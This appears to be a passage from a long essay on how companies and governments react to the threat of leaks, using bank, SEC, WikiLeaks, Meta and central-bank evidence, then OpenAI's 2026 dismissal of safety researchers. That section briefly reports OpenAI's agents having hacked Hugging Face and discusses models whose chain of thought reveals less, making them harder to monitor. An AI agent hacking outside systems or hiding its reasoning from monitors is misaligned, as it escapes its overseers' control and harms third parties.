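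Bank leaks offer a better test, because researchers can study people whom the leak did not expose. In *The Deterrence Effect of Whistleblowing*, Johannesen and Stolper (2017) studied a leak from LGT Bank in Liechtenstein, which they describe as the first such leak from a tax haven. Heinrich Kieber, a computer technician, copied the bank's customer records in 2002 and later sold details of its German customers to German intelligence for about €4.2m. The leak became public on 14 February 2008, when police raided the home of Klaus Zumwinkel, the head of Deutsche Post, on suspicion of tax evasion.

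The study used quarterly figures on foreign-owned deposits in 38 banking centres, 15 of them tax havens. Before the leak, deposits by households and companies had grown at much the same rate in havens and elsewhere. In the first quarter of 2008 they kept growing elsewhere but almost stopped growing in havens, which left haven deposits more than 10% behind. Deposits that banks hold with one another, which have little to do with tax evasion, showed no such gap, so the financial crisis is an unlikely explanation. Government action probably doesn't explain the gap either, since the American case against the Swiss bank UBS began six months later.

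Share prices showed a similar pattern. Swiss banks that later admitted helping Americans evade tax, or that US prosecutors investigated for it, lost 2.2% of their value relative to the market in the four days after the leak. Those under investigation lost 6.1%. Swiss banks with no known link to tax evasion lost nothing. The total loss was around $27bn, far more than the fines the banks eventually paid, which suggests that investors expected customers to stop using secret accounts.

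Johannesen and Stolper then looked at 12 later leaks and announcements about leaked data, including the Panama Papers. The effects were much smaller. Deposits in havens fell behind by about 2.5 points in a quarter, compared with about 12 after the first leak. The later leaks attracted just as many internet searches, so lack of publicity doesn't explain the difference. The most likely reason is that account holders learned from the first leak that bank staff could expose them, and the later ones were only reminders. Similarly, a disclosure at one AI company may frighten the leaders of others most if they had never imagined it could happen.

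It isn't clear that the account holders started telling the tax office about their money. The figures count deposits but not shares or bonds, and deposits are only about a quarter of the financial wealth held in havens. Customers could have moved their money into bonds at the same bank and kept it just as secret. The fall in the banks' share prices is evidence against this, because the banks would have kept the business. But customers could also have closed their accounts, taken the money home and still not told the tax office.

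### Moving the accountants

The clearest contrary evidence concerns foreign companies. *Whistleblowing and Regulatory Arbitrage in Labor* (Lin, Song and Wang, 2025), a working paper, compared 965 foreign companies that had registered with the SEC, and so fell under its whistleblower programme, with 1,650 that operated in the US without registering. The registered companies reduced their number of US-based accountants by 7.0% more than the others did. They had about 26 US accountants on average, so the reduction is roughly two people per company.

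Lin and colleagues found no significant change in the companies' other American staff or their American sales, and the companies hired more accountants abroad, so ordinary cost-cutting does not seem to explain the loss of two accountants. The shift was larger at companies that had more exposure to corruption, relied heavily on the American market, or were based in countries that cooperate less with US regulators. Accountants abroad are much harder for the SEC to reach. They also have less legal protection if they report something, and may break their own country's law by sending documents to a foreign agency.

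The companies made the reduction by hiring fewer people, since a new recruit owes the company no loyalty and might soon learn something awkward. They were more likely to keep their existing accountants, especially senior ones, who already knew the company's secrets and might have become angry if dismissed. In the terms used for the invented company, the foreign companies reduced both n, the number of people who knew, and p, because the people who remained were less likely to talk.

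Foreign companies' accounts also became less reliable by two measures, including the F-score. Lin and colleagues call this evidence suggestive, and it was strongest among companies with larger American operations. The same programme therefore seems to have improved accounts at American companies and worsened them at foreign ones. The researchers' explanation is that American companies have to keep most of their accountants in the US, whereas a multinational can easily move the work. That fits the argument that the threat of reporting leads to secrecy, in which leaders hide what they do if they easily can and otherwise follow the rules. Foreign companies may also have had weaker oversight from the start.

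### Less fraud or better-hidden fraud

The F-score uses published accounts, so it would have stayed high if an American company had kept inventing sales and merely hidden this from more of its staff. This makes the F-score a better guide to conduct than the number of tips, which would fall whether a company stopped lying or got better at hiding it.

A company could still switch to deceptions that don't show up in the figures. Lee mainly used a simple version of the score, but she reports reaching the same conclusion with versions that include more information, such as off-balance-sheet debts. No version would reveal a bribe or a false claim about a product. In 2015, complaints about companies' accounts and disclosures made up only 17.5% of the tips to the SEC, so the studies provide little evidence about most of what whistleblowers report.

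Another difficulty is that Dechow and colleagues built the score from frauds the SEC had discovered, so it may estimate the chance that a company both commits fraud and gets caught. Lee replies that if fewer companies commit fraud and get caught while more tips make fraud easier to catch, fewer must be committing it. That argument depends on the SEC catching a larger share of frauds than before. In the earlier example, 100 companies falsified their accounts and the SEC caught 30. If the programme had taught them to hide the fraud better, so that the SEC caught only 25, the number caught would have fallen without any improvement in conduct. Lee's assumption looks reasonable for American companies, since tips to the SEC rose every year between 2012 and 2015, but much less safe for a company that can move its accountants abroad.

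*Leaks, disclosures and internal communication* (Banerjee, Hu and Kim, 2024) presents a mathematical model in which rewarding leaks can harm a company in a way that published accounts would not show. In the model, a manager can take company money for himself, and he privately tells an employee how the business is going. She uses what he says to do her job, and can leak it to investors for a reward. Larger rewards make the manager steal less and make the share price more accurate. But because investors may hear what he tells her, he also gives her a rosier picture of the business, so she makes worse decisions. If her decisions matter enough to the company, large rewards can make it less valuable overall.

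When the manager can also distort the public accounts, he lies less to the public and more to the employee as rewards rise. If real managers behave like this, a company's F-score could fall while its staff come to know less about the company. There is no data behind this result, but it describes the harm at the invented AI company when safety researchers hear only that a model is "cleared for release".

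Banerjee and colleagues' model also gives a different result from the earlier calculation about hiding, in which a moderate threat led the company to hide the skipped test and a strong one made it run the test. In the model, very large rewards damage the company. The results differ because investors treat any leak as news about the business, so even a manager who has stolen nothing gains from misleading the employee. An AI company that ran its test would have nothing to hide about that test, but if it were publicly listed, it might still want its staff to sound optimistic.

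The more likely explanation is that American companies manipulated their accounts less. The improvement came from the items that companies most often falsify, and two studies using different comparisons both found this. Neither study measured how much the companies concealed from their own staff.

### What would be different at an AI company

SEC rewards can be large, while AI safety laws such as California's SB 53 offer none. This probably makes p lower at an AI company, since Berger and Lee found more deterrence where states paid more. Their study and others of the SEC programme measure what happened when the law began to pay people it already protected. SB 53 protects some employees without paying them, so it resembles American finance law between 2002 and 2011, before the improvement those studies measured. An employee of an AI company can earn a reward only by persuading the SEC that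 a broken safety promise misled investors.

The difference between finance and AI may be smaller than the difference in rewards suggests. Lee notes that most whistleblowers act for ethical reasons, and that paying them could deter some by making the decision look greedy. Many people at AI companies say they worry about the technology, which may give them a stronger ethical motive to report than accountants have. But without a reward, that motive alone has to outweigh an employee's fear of losing her career.

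The chance that outsiders believe a disclosure and act on it, q, is almost certainly lower for AI than for accounting. Accounting rules define revenue, auditors check the books every year, and the SEC can demand documents and testimony. Officials have no comparable agreed rules for judging a skipped safety test.

Finance regulators have also missed warnings. Harry Markopolos, a financial analyst, warned the SEC several times about Bernard Madoff's enormous fraud, and the SEC overlooked his warnings. In *Study shows whistleblower programs marred by cronyism, mismanagement, secrecy* (2022), Alexander Platt, who studied the whistleblower programmes, says "We don't know" whether they would stop another Madoff. In its first ten years the SEC's programme received more than 52,000 tips and rewarded 214 people, or about one for every 240 tips. Many of the tips must have been worthless, and cases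 take years, so this doesn't mean that q was one in 240. It does suggest that a regulator can deter some fraud while acting on a small share of the tips it receives.

One reason may be that the loss, L, is very large when the regulator does act. Compliance Week's *Study* summarises research which found that, in false accounting cases, help from a whistleblower raised penalties by 30% and nearly doubled prison sentences. State false claims laws can make a company pay three times what the government lost. An AI executive who skips a voluntary test faces no prison sentence, and SB 53 caps the company's fine at $1m. The legal part of L is therefore much lower in AI, especially for the person who makes the decision.

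The rest of L is harder to compare. Swiss banks lost far more in market value than in fines, so exposure can be very expensive even without large legal penalties. But those banks made money from secrecy, and customers left because the banks could no longer provide it. Most customers of an AI company are paying for a useful model, and a skipped test doesn't make it less useful to them. Resignations are probably a bigger worry for an AI company than for a bank, but no study of finance measures how much they add to L.

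n could be higher or lower in AI than in finance. The twenty people who know about a skipped test may outnumber those who know about a false entry in the accounts, but finance has many witnesses outside the company. Lee cites a study of 216 corporate frauds between 1996 and 2004, in which employees were the most common whistleblowers but accounted for only 12%, followed by the media, financial analysts and investors who bet against the company. Those outsiders can become suspicious by reading published accounts, whereas people outside an AI company have nothing to read about a test it never published.

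More witnesses would not make up for the other differences. If thirty people knew about the skipped test instead of twenty, but each had a 1% chance of disclosing it and outsiders acted on 40% of disclosures, the expected loss would be about $31m, half the original figure, and the company would skip the test.

Some of the improvement in finance also came from companies correcting past misconduct, which AI companies may not be able to do. False accounts usually last for several reporting periods, so a manager who hears about a new reward has time to correct them quietly before a colleague reports them. The SEC and the Department of Justice treat companies better if they report their own violations, which gives even honest executives a reason to look for problems. An AI company that skipped a test can't correct this in the same way once people are using the model. If the test was voluntary,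 there is also no prosecutor to reward the company for admitting that it skipped it.

Accounting researchers could calculate F-scores only because listed companies have to publish their accounts in a standard form. Nothing similar exists for safety tests. If SB 53 reduced the number of skipped tests by 17%, outsiders would have no figures showing the fall, and they could not tell whether companies were skipping fewer tests or hiding the skipped ones better.

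## Whether organisations hide more after leaks: evidence from companies and governments

Published financial accounts can show that a company has become more honest with investors, but not how much it hides from its own staff. Organisations that have suffered a leak offer better evidence of internal secrecy, because their leaders announced new restrictions, employees argued about them, and some later described them to Congress or a court.

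Leaders learn from a leak that their staff are more willing to talk than they had assumed, so how they respond is a reasonable guide to what leaders do when the threat of disclosure rises. But a leak also brings lawsuits, hearings and hostile headlines, which can make an organisation secretive even if its leaders don't expect another leak. Leaders who fear a leak that hasn't happened can restrict information earlier and more quietly, which leaves researchers less to study.

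### Government databases after WikiLeaks

In 2010 WikiLeaks published hundreds of thousands of US military and diplomatic documents that Chelsea Manning, an army intelligence analyst in Iraq, had copied from a classified network. Manning could read cables from embassies around the world because the government had linked many of its databases after the September 2001 attacks, in response to agencies' failure to share what they knew. In November 2010 the State Department disconnected its cable database from the military's network.

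President Obama made a lasting response in October 2011 by signing *Executive Order 13587*, published in the Federal Register. It required every agency with classified networks to set up a programme for detecting and preventing "insider threats" and to put a senior official in charge of protecting and sharing information. According to the White House fact sheet on the order, *Safeguarding the U.S. Government's Classified Information and Networks*, agencies had already limited the number of people who could copy files onto removable devices, and were tightening their systems so that people could see only what their jobs required. The White House attributed these reforms to WikiLeaks.

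These steps count as concealment, since they made exposure less likely without changing what the government did. They also had a good justification, because cables can name people who speak to American diplomats in confidence. Obama barred the new bodies from trying to deter or detect disclosures that whistleblower laws protect. That may not reassure an official with a lawful complaint, because a system that tracks who opens which files would also record the files she read before complaining.

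Harm to information sharing is much harder to establish, because analysts who never see a useful cable don't know what they missed. The White House said it did not want to undo the progress agencies had made in sharing information since 2001, and Obama required a yearly report on successes and shortcomings in both sharing and protecting it. This shows that the government saw the danger, but not whether it avoided it.

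Julian Assange had predicted that leaks would make governments cut their internal communication and then think less clearly. The first part came true in this case, but there is little evidence for the second. The restrictions also failed to prevent another large leak in 2013, when Edward Snowden, a systems administrator working as a contractor for the National Security Agency (NSA), gave secret documents to journalists. Matching access to people's jobs offers little protection against somebody whose job requires a great deal of access.

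### Facebook's closed discussion groups

Facebook's response to Frances Haugen is closer to the situation at the invented AI company, because she exposed Facebook's own research on the harm its products did. Haugen, whom Facebook had hired to help protect elections from interference, left in 2021 with thousands of internal documents, which The Wall Street Journal used for a series that September. In October, according to Fox Business' *Facebook restricts employee access to some internal discussion groups*, the company confirmed that it was limiting who could read staff discussions on topics such as platform safety and elections. The Independent quoted an announcement in which an engineering director blamed an increase in "Integrity-related leaks". Integrity is Facebook's name for its platform safety work.

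Facebook renamed itself Meta later that month. In November, Heath (2021), in *Meta goes into lockdown*, drew on interviews and internal posts to describe how far the changes went:

- Ten of the 70 talks that the company had already approved for an internal research conference went through a second, stricter review.
- Two talks disappeared from the programme. One was about efforts to combat hate speech and bullying, and the other was advice for researchers on coping with constant bad press about their employer.
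- Senior leaders slowed the release of safety research inside the company and asked for extra reviews before researchers shared it, even in private groups.
- A new system called the Integrity Umbrella gave safety staff automatic access to the closed groups. Other employees had to be on its list or fill in a form.

Meta told Heath that it was changing how staff shared information and was still "committed to an open culture". The restrictions are therefore well established, although some details come only from Heath's sources.

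Just over 6,000 of Facebook's more than 68,000 employees worked on integrity. Closing the integrity groups to most other employees still left far too many people with access to keep a secret reliably. If only one employee in 10,000 were willing to leak, there would be a 45% chance that at least one of the 6,000 was. Several employees pointed out that the restriction would not have stopped Haugen, who worked in integrity when she collected the documents.

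The people the policy did shut out were mostly those building the products. A senior engineer who had worked both on and outside Facebook's integrity teams wrote that the rest of the company already understood safety poorly, and that isolating these discussions could harm users. Matt Perault, a former policy director at Facebook, told Heath that the policy was "totally prudent" and that it would also lead to worse decisions. Both were making predictions, and nobody has measured whether the restrictions had these effects.

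Some of this might have happened without Haugen. The company had grown well beyond the 17,000 employees it had at the end of 2016, and Mark Zuckerberg had said in 2020 that it would curb internal arguments about divisive political subjects. In an internal post, the senior executive Andrew Bosworth said the change was not a response to any particular leak. He argued that employees in such a large company seldom come across useful information by chance, and that people would write more frankly in closed groups than in open ones, where they worried about readers who lacked the context. But the director who announced the restrictions gave leaks as the reason, and the timing is hard to explain otherwise.

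Heath judged that the leaked documents had not yet meaningfully changed Facebook's products. That is slightly harsh, since in September the company had paused its plan for a children's version of Instagram. Still, it restricted its staff's access to safety research faster than it acted on most of the findings.

### Paying staff to stay

Leaders with something to hide can also try to make the people who know about it less willing to talk. The main evidence comes from *Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting* (Call, Kedia and Rajgopal, 2016), a study of the stock options companies grant to ordinary employees.

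An option is the right to buy a share at a fixed price. Suppose an employee can pay $100 for a share that trades at $120, for a gain of $20. If news of false accounts cuts the share price by 15%, to $102, her gain falls by 90%, to $2, so she has proportionally much more to lose from the news than an ordinary shareholder.

The study covers 663 companies that faced shareholder actions over their financial reporting. While they were misreporting, they granted ordinary employees options over an average of 2.49% of their shares, compared with 1.62% at similar companies. They also granted more than in their own years without violations. According to Posner's (2016) summary, the misreporting companies that attracted a whistleblower had granted options over 1.37% of their shares, compared with 2.44% at those that did not.

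We would expect this pattern if companies were buying silence, but other explanations could produce it too. In a published discussion of the study, the accounting professor Richard Sloan calls the evidence "largely circumstantial" and says further research is needed to rule out alternatives. Options may, for example, make employees want a higher share price and therefore willing to help inflate it. If so, the options would help cause the misconduct, and nobody would need to have planned the silence. Holderness, Huffman and Lewis-Western (2019), in *Rank and File Equity Compensation and Earnings Management*, found that companies which gave ordinary staff more options also did more to manage their reported profits, mostly through business decisions, such as cutting useful spending to reach a target, and less through accounting judgments.

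The sample includes only companies that somebody accused, so it may miss any that successfully bought everybody's silence. The data also don't measure what managers intended. The study still has an advantage over the cases of WikiLeaks and Facebook, because no leak prompted the extra options. If Call and colleagues are right, companies granted them because an employee *might* talk.

### Contracts and dismissals

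Companies can also ask for silence in writing. Since 2011 the SEC's Rule 21F-17 has banned obstructing people from reporting possible securities violations to the agency, including by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. In its first case under the rule, in 2015, the SEC fined the engineering company KBR $130,000 for asking witnesses in some internal investigations to sign a statement warning that they could lose their jobs if they discussed the matter with outsiders without permission from its lawyers. In 2023 the hedge fund D. E. Shaw paid $10m over its agreements with employees. To receive deferred pay, departing employees had to declare that they had not filed any complaints with the government.

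These cases show that the companies used the wording, but not that it silenced anyone. The SEC acknowledged that it knew of no KBR employee whom the statement had stopped from coming forward. The cases also don't show that companies wrote such clauses because the SEC had begun paying for tips. Lawyers copy standard confidentiality terms from one contract to the next, so some of the wording may predate the rule.

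Meta's treatment of people who have already spoken is easier to interpret. In early 2025 it fired "roughly 20" employees for leaking and said it expected to fire more, according to Heath's *Meta is firing about 20 employees for leaking information*. It also enforced an arbitration clause that barred Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director, from promoting her critical book about the company, Transformer reported. Meta was responding to actual disclosures, but remaining employees could infer how it might treat future ones.

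Bosworth told staff around the time of the dismissals that people expect leaks to put pressure on the company to change, but "the opposite is more likely", The Verge reported. If he is right, an employee who leaks evidence of a broken promise may make the company more determined to carry on. But an executive who gave way to leaks would also have reason to say this, because admitting that leaks work would encourage more of them.

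### Lawyers in the research

The most serious claims about record thinning also concern Meta. In September 2025 two former Meta researchers, Jason Sattizahn and Cayce Savage, testified to a Senate subcommittee about research on children who used the company's virtual reality headsets. Sattizahn said five other current and former employees, all researchers, had taken part in the disclosure.

The researchers say the rules changed after Haugen's disclosures, and *Meta suppressed children's safety research, four whistleblowers claim* dates the change to six weeks later. It also reports that Meta suggested two ways to limit the risk of sensitive research. Researchers could involve lawyers, so that legal privilege would protect their messages from opponents in court, or write about their findings more vaguely, avoiding terms such as "not compliant".

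In *Written Statement of Jason Sattizahn*, Sattizahn (2025) alleges that lawyers had to approve plans, data and reports at every stage, and that Meta softened or erased findings after researchers had written them. He also says the company had recordings and notes destroyed, leaving only the researchers' memories. PBS's *Meta whistleblowers testify on child safety research before Senate Judiciary Committee* describes his best-known example, an interview in Germany in which a teenage boy said that strangers had sexually propositioned him and his younger brother in virtual reality. Sattizahn says his supervisor ordered the recording deleted.

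Meta rejected this account, and Savage (2025), in *Questions for the Record for Cayce Savage*, answered its denials one by one. Their main disagreements were:

| Subject | Meta's position | Savage's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Lawyers' powers | Lawyers advise, but research leaders choose the studies. Lawyers never edit results. | Lawyers repeatedly approved and rejected studies and edited results. |
| The German recording | Any deletion would have been to comply with privacy laws on children under 13. | The laws did not apply, because the team was interviewing the boys' mother, who had consented. |
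| Why the rules changed after Haugen | To make research accurate and useful to product teams. | Research leaders and a lawyer told her it was to protect researchers if their work leaked. |
| How much research Meta did | It has approved almost 180 studies of safety and well-being in virtual reality since 2022. | Approval doesn't mean that a study took place or could ask the important questions. |

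The two sides agree that the rules changed after Haugen's disclosures but disagree about the purpose. Savage says the reason she heard was that somebody might leak the work, which would make the new rules a precaution against the next leak as well as a reaction to the last one. An internal document she quotes also suggests this. In it, the company told staff to balance its "culture of openness" against the risks of "conducting and sharing research on sensitive topics and populations".

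A lawsuit in which the District of Columbia accuses Meta of harming teenagers' mental health provides some independent support for the researchers. Meta argued that legal privilege protected its lawyers' communications with researchers. According to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Loses Bid to Block Internal Docs on Teen Mental Health*, Judge Yvonne Williams wrote that the lawyers had explicitly advised researchers to "remove", "block" and "limit" their research, and did so to limit the company's potential liability. She applied the crime-fraud exception, which removes the privilege when a client uses legal advice to commit or cover up a crime or fraud. Meta disagreed with the ruling and said that "no research findings were deleted or destroyed", according to Engadget's *Meta lawyers tried to block internal research showing teen harm, judge rules*.

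Williams had to find only probable cause, a much lower standard than proof at trial, and not every judge has agreed with her. In January 2026 a federal judge in California said the crime-fraud exception didn't apply to certain Meta documents about research on young users, according to *No Crime-Fraud Exception For Meta Docs In Discovery Row* (Field, 2026). The US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, argued in *U.S. Chamber Coalition Amicus Brief* (2026) that Williams's approach could strip protection from routine advice about avoiding lawsuits. The Chamber (2026) reported that the District's Court of Appeals declined in July to overturn her decision because it found no "clear and indisputable error", a test that an incorrect ruling can pass.

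There is therefore reasonably good evidence that Meta's lawyers influenced what researchers wrote, and a judge has concluded that they did so to reduce the company's legal risk. The destruction of evidence remains an allegation. It is also unclear how much Haugen's leak increased the lawyers' involvement, since the company was facing many lawsuits by then and says its lawyers had long worked with research teams.

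If the testimony is accurate, Meta avoided learning sensitive findings as well as keeping them out of writing. Sattizahn says the company removed questions about emotional and psychological harm from his surveys because it considered the answers too "risky" to know. Savage says its lawyers never allowed her to do research with children under 13, although she was supporting a project to lower the minimum age for the headsets from 13 to 10. She used public app reviews instead to find out how children were being harmed. An AI company with the same fear might skip a dangerous-capability test that it had never promised to run.

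Secrecy didn't keep the story inside Meta. The researchers gave Congress documents about the restrictions, and Savage wrote that some of the whistleblowers still worked at the company. In 2021 an engineer, commenting on the closing of the discussion groups, had warned that it might cause "more leaks from disillusioned employees". That prediction seems to have been right, although nobody knows how many leaks the restrictions prevented.

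### Central bankers who learned they were on the record

None of these cases lets us compare how well people did their work before and after they started to fear exposure, but the case of the Federal Open Market Committee, which sets US interest rates, does. For years its staff had recorded meetings to help write the minutes, and most members did not know that the staff had kept the transcripts. In October 1993, under pressure from Congress, the chairman, Alan Greenspan, acknowledged that the transcripts existed. The committee soon agreed to publish them with a five-year delay.

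*Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC* (Hansen, McMahon and Prat, 2018) used the transcripts to study how the discussions changed. Software grouped words that tended to occur together into topics, which let the researchers measure how many subjects each member raised and how closely one member's remarks resembled another's. The new policy applied to everyone at once, leaving no unaffected committee for comparison, so the researchers compared newcomers with veterans. Newcomers still have a reputation to build, so they should care more about how they will look in a published transcript.

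Newcomers did change more. When describing the state of the economy, they covered a wider range of topics and cited more figures, which suggests that they prepared better. The researchers call this discipline. When debating interest rates, newcomers asked fewer questions, interjected less and spoke more like Greenspan, which the researchers call conformity.

Better preparation and weaker debate have opposite effects, so the researchers also measured influence by checking whether other members later discussed the topics newcomers had raised. Newcomers became more influential after 1993, which suggests that discipline outweighed conformity overall.

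The study provides the best measurement of both effects together, but it examines a gentler form of exposure than a leak. Members knew that the public would be able to read the whole discussion five years later, when it would matter much less. A researcher at an AI company who fears a leak has to worry that a newspaper will print the worst sentence of her memo next week, so she has more reason to write something bland. The central bankers also had no broken promise to hide. The transcripts would not show whether they had begun settling disagreements by telephone before the meeting.

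Losing newcomers' questions is a particular concern for safety work. At the invented AI company, a junior engineer could easily be the one who notices that the team tested the wrong version of the model. She might prepare more carefully for the meeting because the notes could leak, and then not ask about it.

### When exposure led to more openness

Exposure also made the central bank more open, and it has published its transcripts ever since. After Snowden's disclosures, American intelligence agencies became more secretive in some ways and more open in others. The government charged him with espionage, and agencies tightened their internal security. But they also began to declassify court opinions and publish yearly figures on their surveillance, and in 2015 Congress ended the bulk collection of Americans' phone records that Snowden had revealed. KBR also rewrote its statement after the SEC's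 case to tell employees they could report to government agencies without asking the company.

Exposure may also improve the way companies handle complaints. Karl Koch, the whistleblowing campaigner, told Transformer that companies often improve their internal reporting channels when countries protect whistleblowers. Companies that expect staff to go to a regulator have a reason to offer them a way to report problems internally first. Koch offered no figures, but his claim fits the finding that companies with weak complaint systems improved their financial accounts most after the SEC began offering rewards to whistleblowers.

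In the clearest of these cases, somebody outside the organisation could force a change. Congress was pressing the central bank and could rewrite the surveillance laws, and the SEC could take KBR to court. Congress also held hearings after Haugen's disclosures, but Sattizahn complained that Meta responded by controlling its research more tightly, and he told senators it was "incapable of change without being forced by Congress". He is a critic arguing against Meta, and four or five famous cases can't establish a rule. They suggest, though, that leaders are more likely to respond with openness when they can no longer keep things secret.

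### How the evidence compares

Compartmentalisation is the best-evidenced response to leaks. Both the US government and Facebook announced that they were restricting access to information and gave leaks as a reason. Organisations also seem to respond to the mere possibility of disclosure. Foreign companies hired fewer accountants in the US once the SEC began paying for tips, and researchers could compare them with companies outside the programme. There is much less evidence that compartmentalisation makes organisations work worse, and most of it is employees' predictions.

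The evidence on loyalty is reasonable for pay and weak for everything else. Companies that misreported granted more stock options, though their reasons are unclear. The SEC's cases show that some employers used written documents to discourage reporting, but not that this worked. This evidence doesn't show whether managers pass over people who seem likely to talk, which would be the most damaging form of loyalty screening and the hardest to prove.

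Some of the most detailed accounts are of record thinning, but they largely concern one company, which disputes them. This may be a poor indication of how common the practice is, because an organisation that is good at keeping things out of writing will leave few documents for a court to find.

These cases offer almost no evidence that organisations respond to leaks by promising less openness. Facebook kept "Be Open" as a company value but changed what it meant. Bosworth told staff that a culture could be open without giving everyone unrestricted access to information. In November 2021 the company still told applicants on its recruiting website that it worked hard to let everybody see as much as possible.

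## What AI companies have done under the threat of disclosure, 2024 to 2026

OpenAI is the clearest example of how an AI company treats staff it suspects of disclosure. On 1 October 2026 it dismissed three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, after a search for the source of a leak. The company and the researchers disagree about the reasons, and most of the evidence is private.

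### The leak inquiry at OpenAI

The leak concerned how OpenAI's newest model reasons. Many current models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and safety researchers read this text, called the chain of thought, for signs that a model is planning something it shouldn't. OpenAI's staff used it to work out what the company's agents had been doing when they hacked Hugging Face. A model that does more of its reasoning internally may be more capable, but it is harder to monitor. According to the letter that Korbak and colleagues published after the dismissals, Korbak's job included finding out why the chain of thought had become less informative in models like GPT-6 Astra.

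The Wall Street Journal reconstructed what happened in an article that also appeared as Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*:

- **Summer 2026.** Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research, drafted a proposal that companies should avoid models that write down less of their reasoning. Balesni posted a link to it in an OpenAI Slack channel with two dozen members, including the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.
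- **August.** Balesni and others at OpenAI wrote a similar proposal. He says he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive, got permission to speak to Greenblatt about it, and sent him a version without company secrets. Meanwhile Korbak was OpenAI's contact for METR's investigation of the hack. METR had hired Greenblatt to help, and Korbak talked to him on OpenAI's Slack and on the messaging app Signal.
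- **1 September.** The Information, a technology news site, reported that Astra used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. Pachocki called the report "confused".
- **Later in September.** OpenAI told staff that it was investigating the leak. Its security team called in the three researchers, among others, and asked them to unlock their personal phones. Balesni says the team suspected that Greenblatt was behind the leak and wanted to read the messages that the researchers had exchanged with him on Signal. Some of the researchers had set those chats to delete messages automatically.
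- **1 October.** About a week after the phone checks, OpenAI called the three to separate meetings, all at 2 p.m., and dismissed them.

In a 9 October statement reproduced by Financial Express, OpenAI's research leaders said the three had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the investigation had found "a significant breach of trust" beyond anything in the researchers' letter. They said the decision was not about raising safety concerns and that the company had never dismissed anyone for that. OpenAI later referred to a "pattern of misconduct", according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*, but did not publish details. It told the Journal that Signal was not an approved channel, though using it was not the only reason for the dismissals.

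The researchers deny being The Information's source and say they never dealt with outsiders beyond what their jobs required. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him, though not in writing, that he was fired for the way he communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added, in a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Balesni says he heard that he was speaking too much to outside safety groups.

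Wang says OpenAI gave her a different reason, that she had repeatedly opened an executive's email. She says the company had given her access to the inbox for recruiting, and that she had asked it to remove that access nearly a year earlier. She says she then opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it immediately. An OpenAI spokeswoman told the Journal that the company had no problem with the access itself, so it is unclear what it objected to.

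Outsiders therefore don't know what information the three allegedly mishandled, who received it, or whether any of it reached a journalist. Greenblatt denies leaking to The Information. The deleted messages can't establish whether OpenAI's allegations are true. The company may have strong evidence that it can't publish without repeating the leak, or it may have very little.

OpenAI did have good reasons to look for a leaker. A model's internal design is very valuable to competitors, and The Free Press Journal noted that the 2026 dismissals came weeks after the arrest of a Saudi national accused of bugging sensitive discussions at OpenAI. In April 2024, the company had also fired Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov over alleged leaks after an internal investigation, according to Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*. Aschenbrenner, who worked on controlling very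 capable AI, said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. In both years, OpenAI treated as misconduct what a safety researcher regarded as normal work with colleagues elsewhere.

Retaliation is harder to establish. Balesni wrote, in a post quoted in ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), that he believed OpenAI had fired the three researchers for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests. After the Journal's article appeared, he was less certain and said part of him wished it had been a badly run investigation by tired and paranoid people. OpenAI had let the three argue with its leaders for months, which counts somewhat against a plan to silence them. But a company that tolerates internal criticism may still object strongly when the same critics talk to outsiders.

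### What their colleagues can infer

Even if OpenAI was right to dismiss all three, their colleagues have to guess which behaviour was the problem. The letter describes internal policies that staff were still developing during the Hugging Face investigation. An engineer who doesn't know whether Korbak's mistake was the app, the subject or the number of conversations has to avoid all of them to be safe, which rules out some conversations that OpenAI would have welcomed.

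Nervousness among engineers could easily spoil an evaluator's work, even if nobody lies or refuses to answer a question. Suppose METR interviews ten engineers who all know that a monitoring system failed, and each is independently 30% likely to mention it. METR has a 97% chance of hearing about the failure. If nervousness cuts each engineer's chance to 10%, METR's chance falls to 65%. If OpenAI then lets METR meet only five of the ten, it falls to 41%.

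Korbak told the Journal that former colleagues are now afraid to talk to third parties and to raise safety concerns. Wang fears that they won't tell auditors what is really happening. These claims come from one side of the dispute, and OpenAI says spirited debates about safety happen there every day. At least some staff were still willing to talk. On 24 November, nearly eight weeks after the dismissals, Axios described debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI, based on accounts from more than two dozen people.

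The dismissals may have discouraged OpenAI's employees from talking to METR more than they discouraged leaks to reporters, though the company's leaders presumably prefer that employees talk to METR. An engineer who meets METR in OpenAI's offices does so under her own name, perhaps with a colleague present, whereas a reporter will keep her identity secret. After the dismissals, talking to a reporter looks safer by comparison, even though OpenAI had invited METR in and never wanted the reporter to know anything.

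The phone checks could also make staff keep fewer records. Korbak calls disappearing messages a "basic security best practice" in Silicon Valley, and they protect secrets if somebody steals a phone. But they also destroy the proof an insider would need to show later that managers had ignored her. The term "record thinning" usually refers to what leaders do, but frightened employees can do it too, which makes outsiders less likely to believe them.

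### From "employee-like access" to a list of approved staff

Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* reported that lawmakers had taken notice of the case. The researchers worried that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to abandon outside evaluators, but on 16 November it announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, which will examine its models and safeguards from inside the company. These agreements can be compared with Sam Altman's promise on 12 September to give evaluators "employee-like access".

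Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) and Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) describe several limits:

- Apollo may talk freely only to employees whom OpenAI has approved. If anyone else approaches its team, Apollo has to inform OpenAI before a substantive conversation.
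- None of the four can read the company's internal Slack.
- In many cases OpenAI must approve each member of the outside team.
- METR's first assessment is narrower than the one it had proposed in October.

Apollo also can't publish anything based on what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). In the example of the invented company, these rules reduce both p and q, because an employee who approaches Apollo without approval has to accept that her employer will find out, and Apollo can't publish a claim on her word alone.

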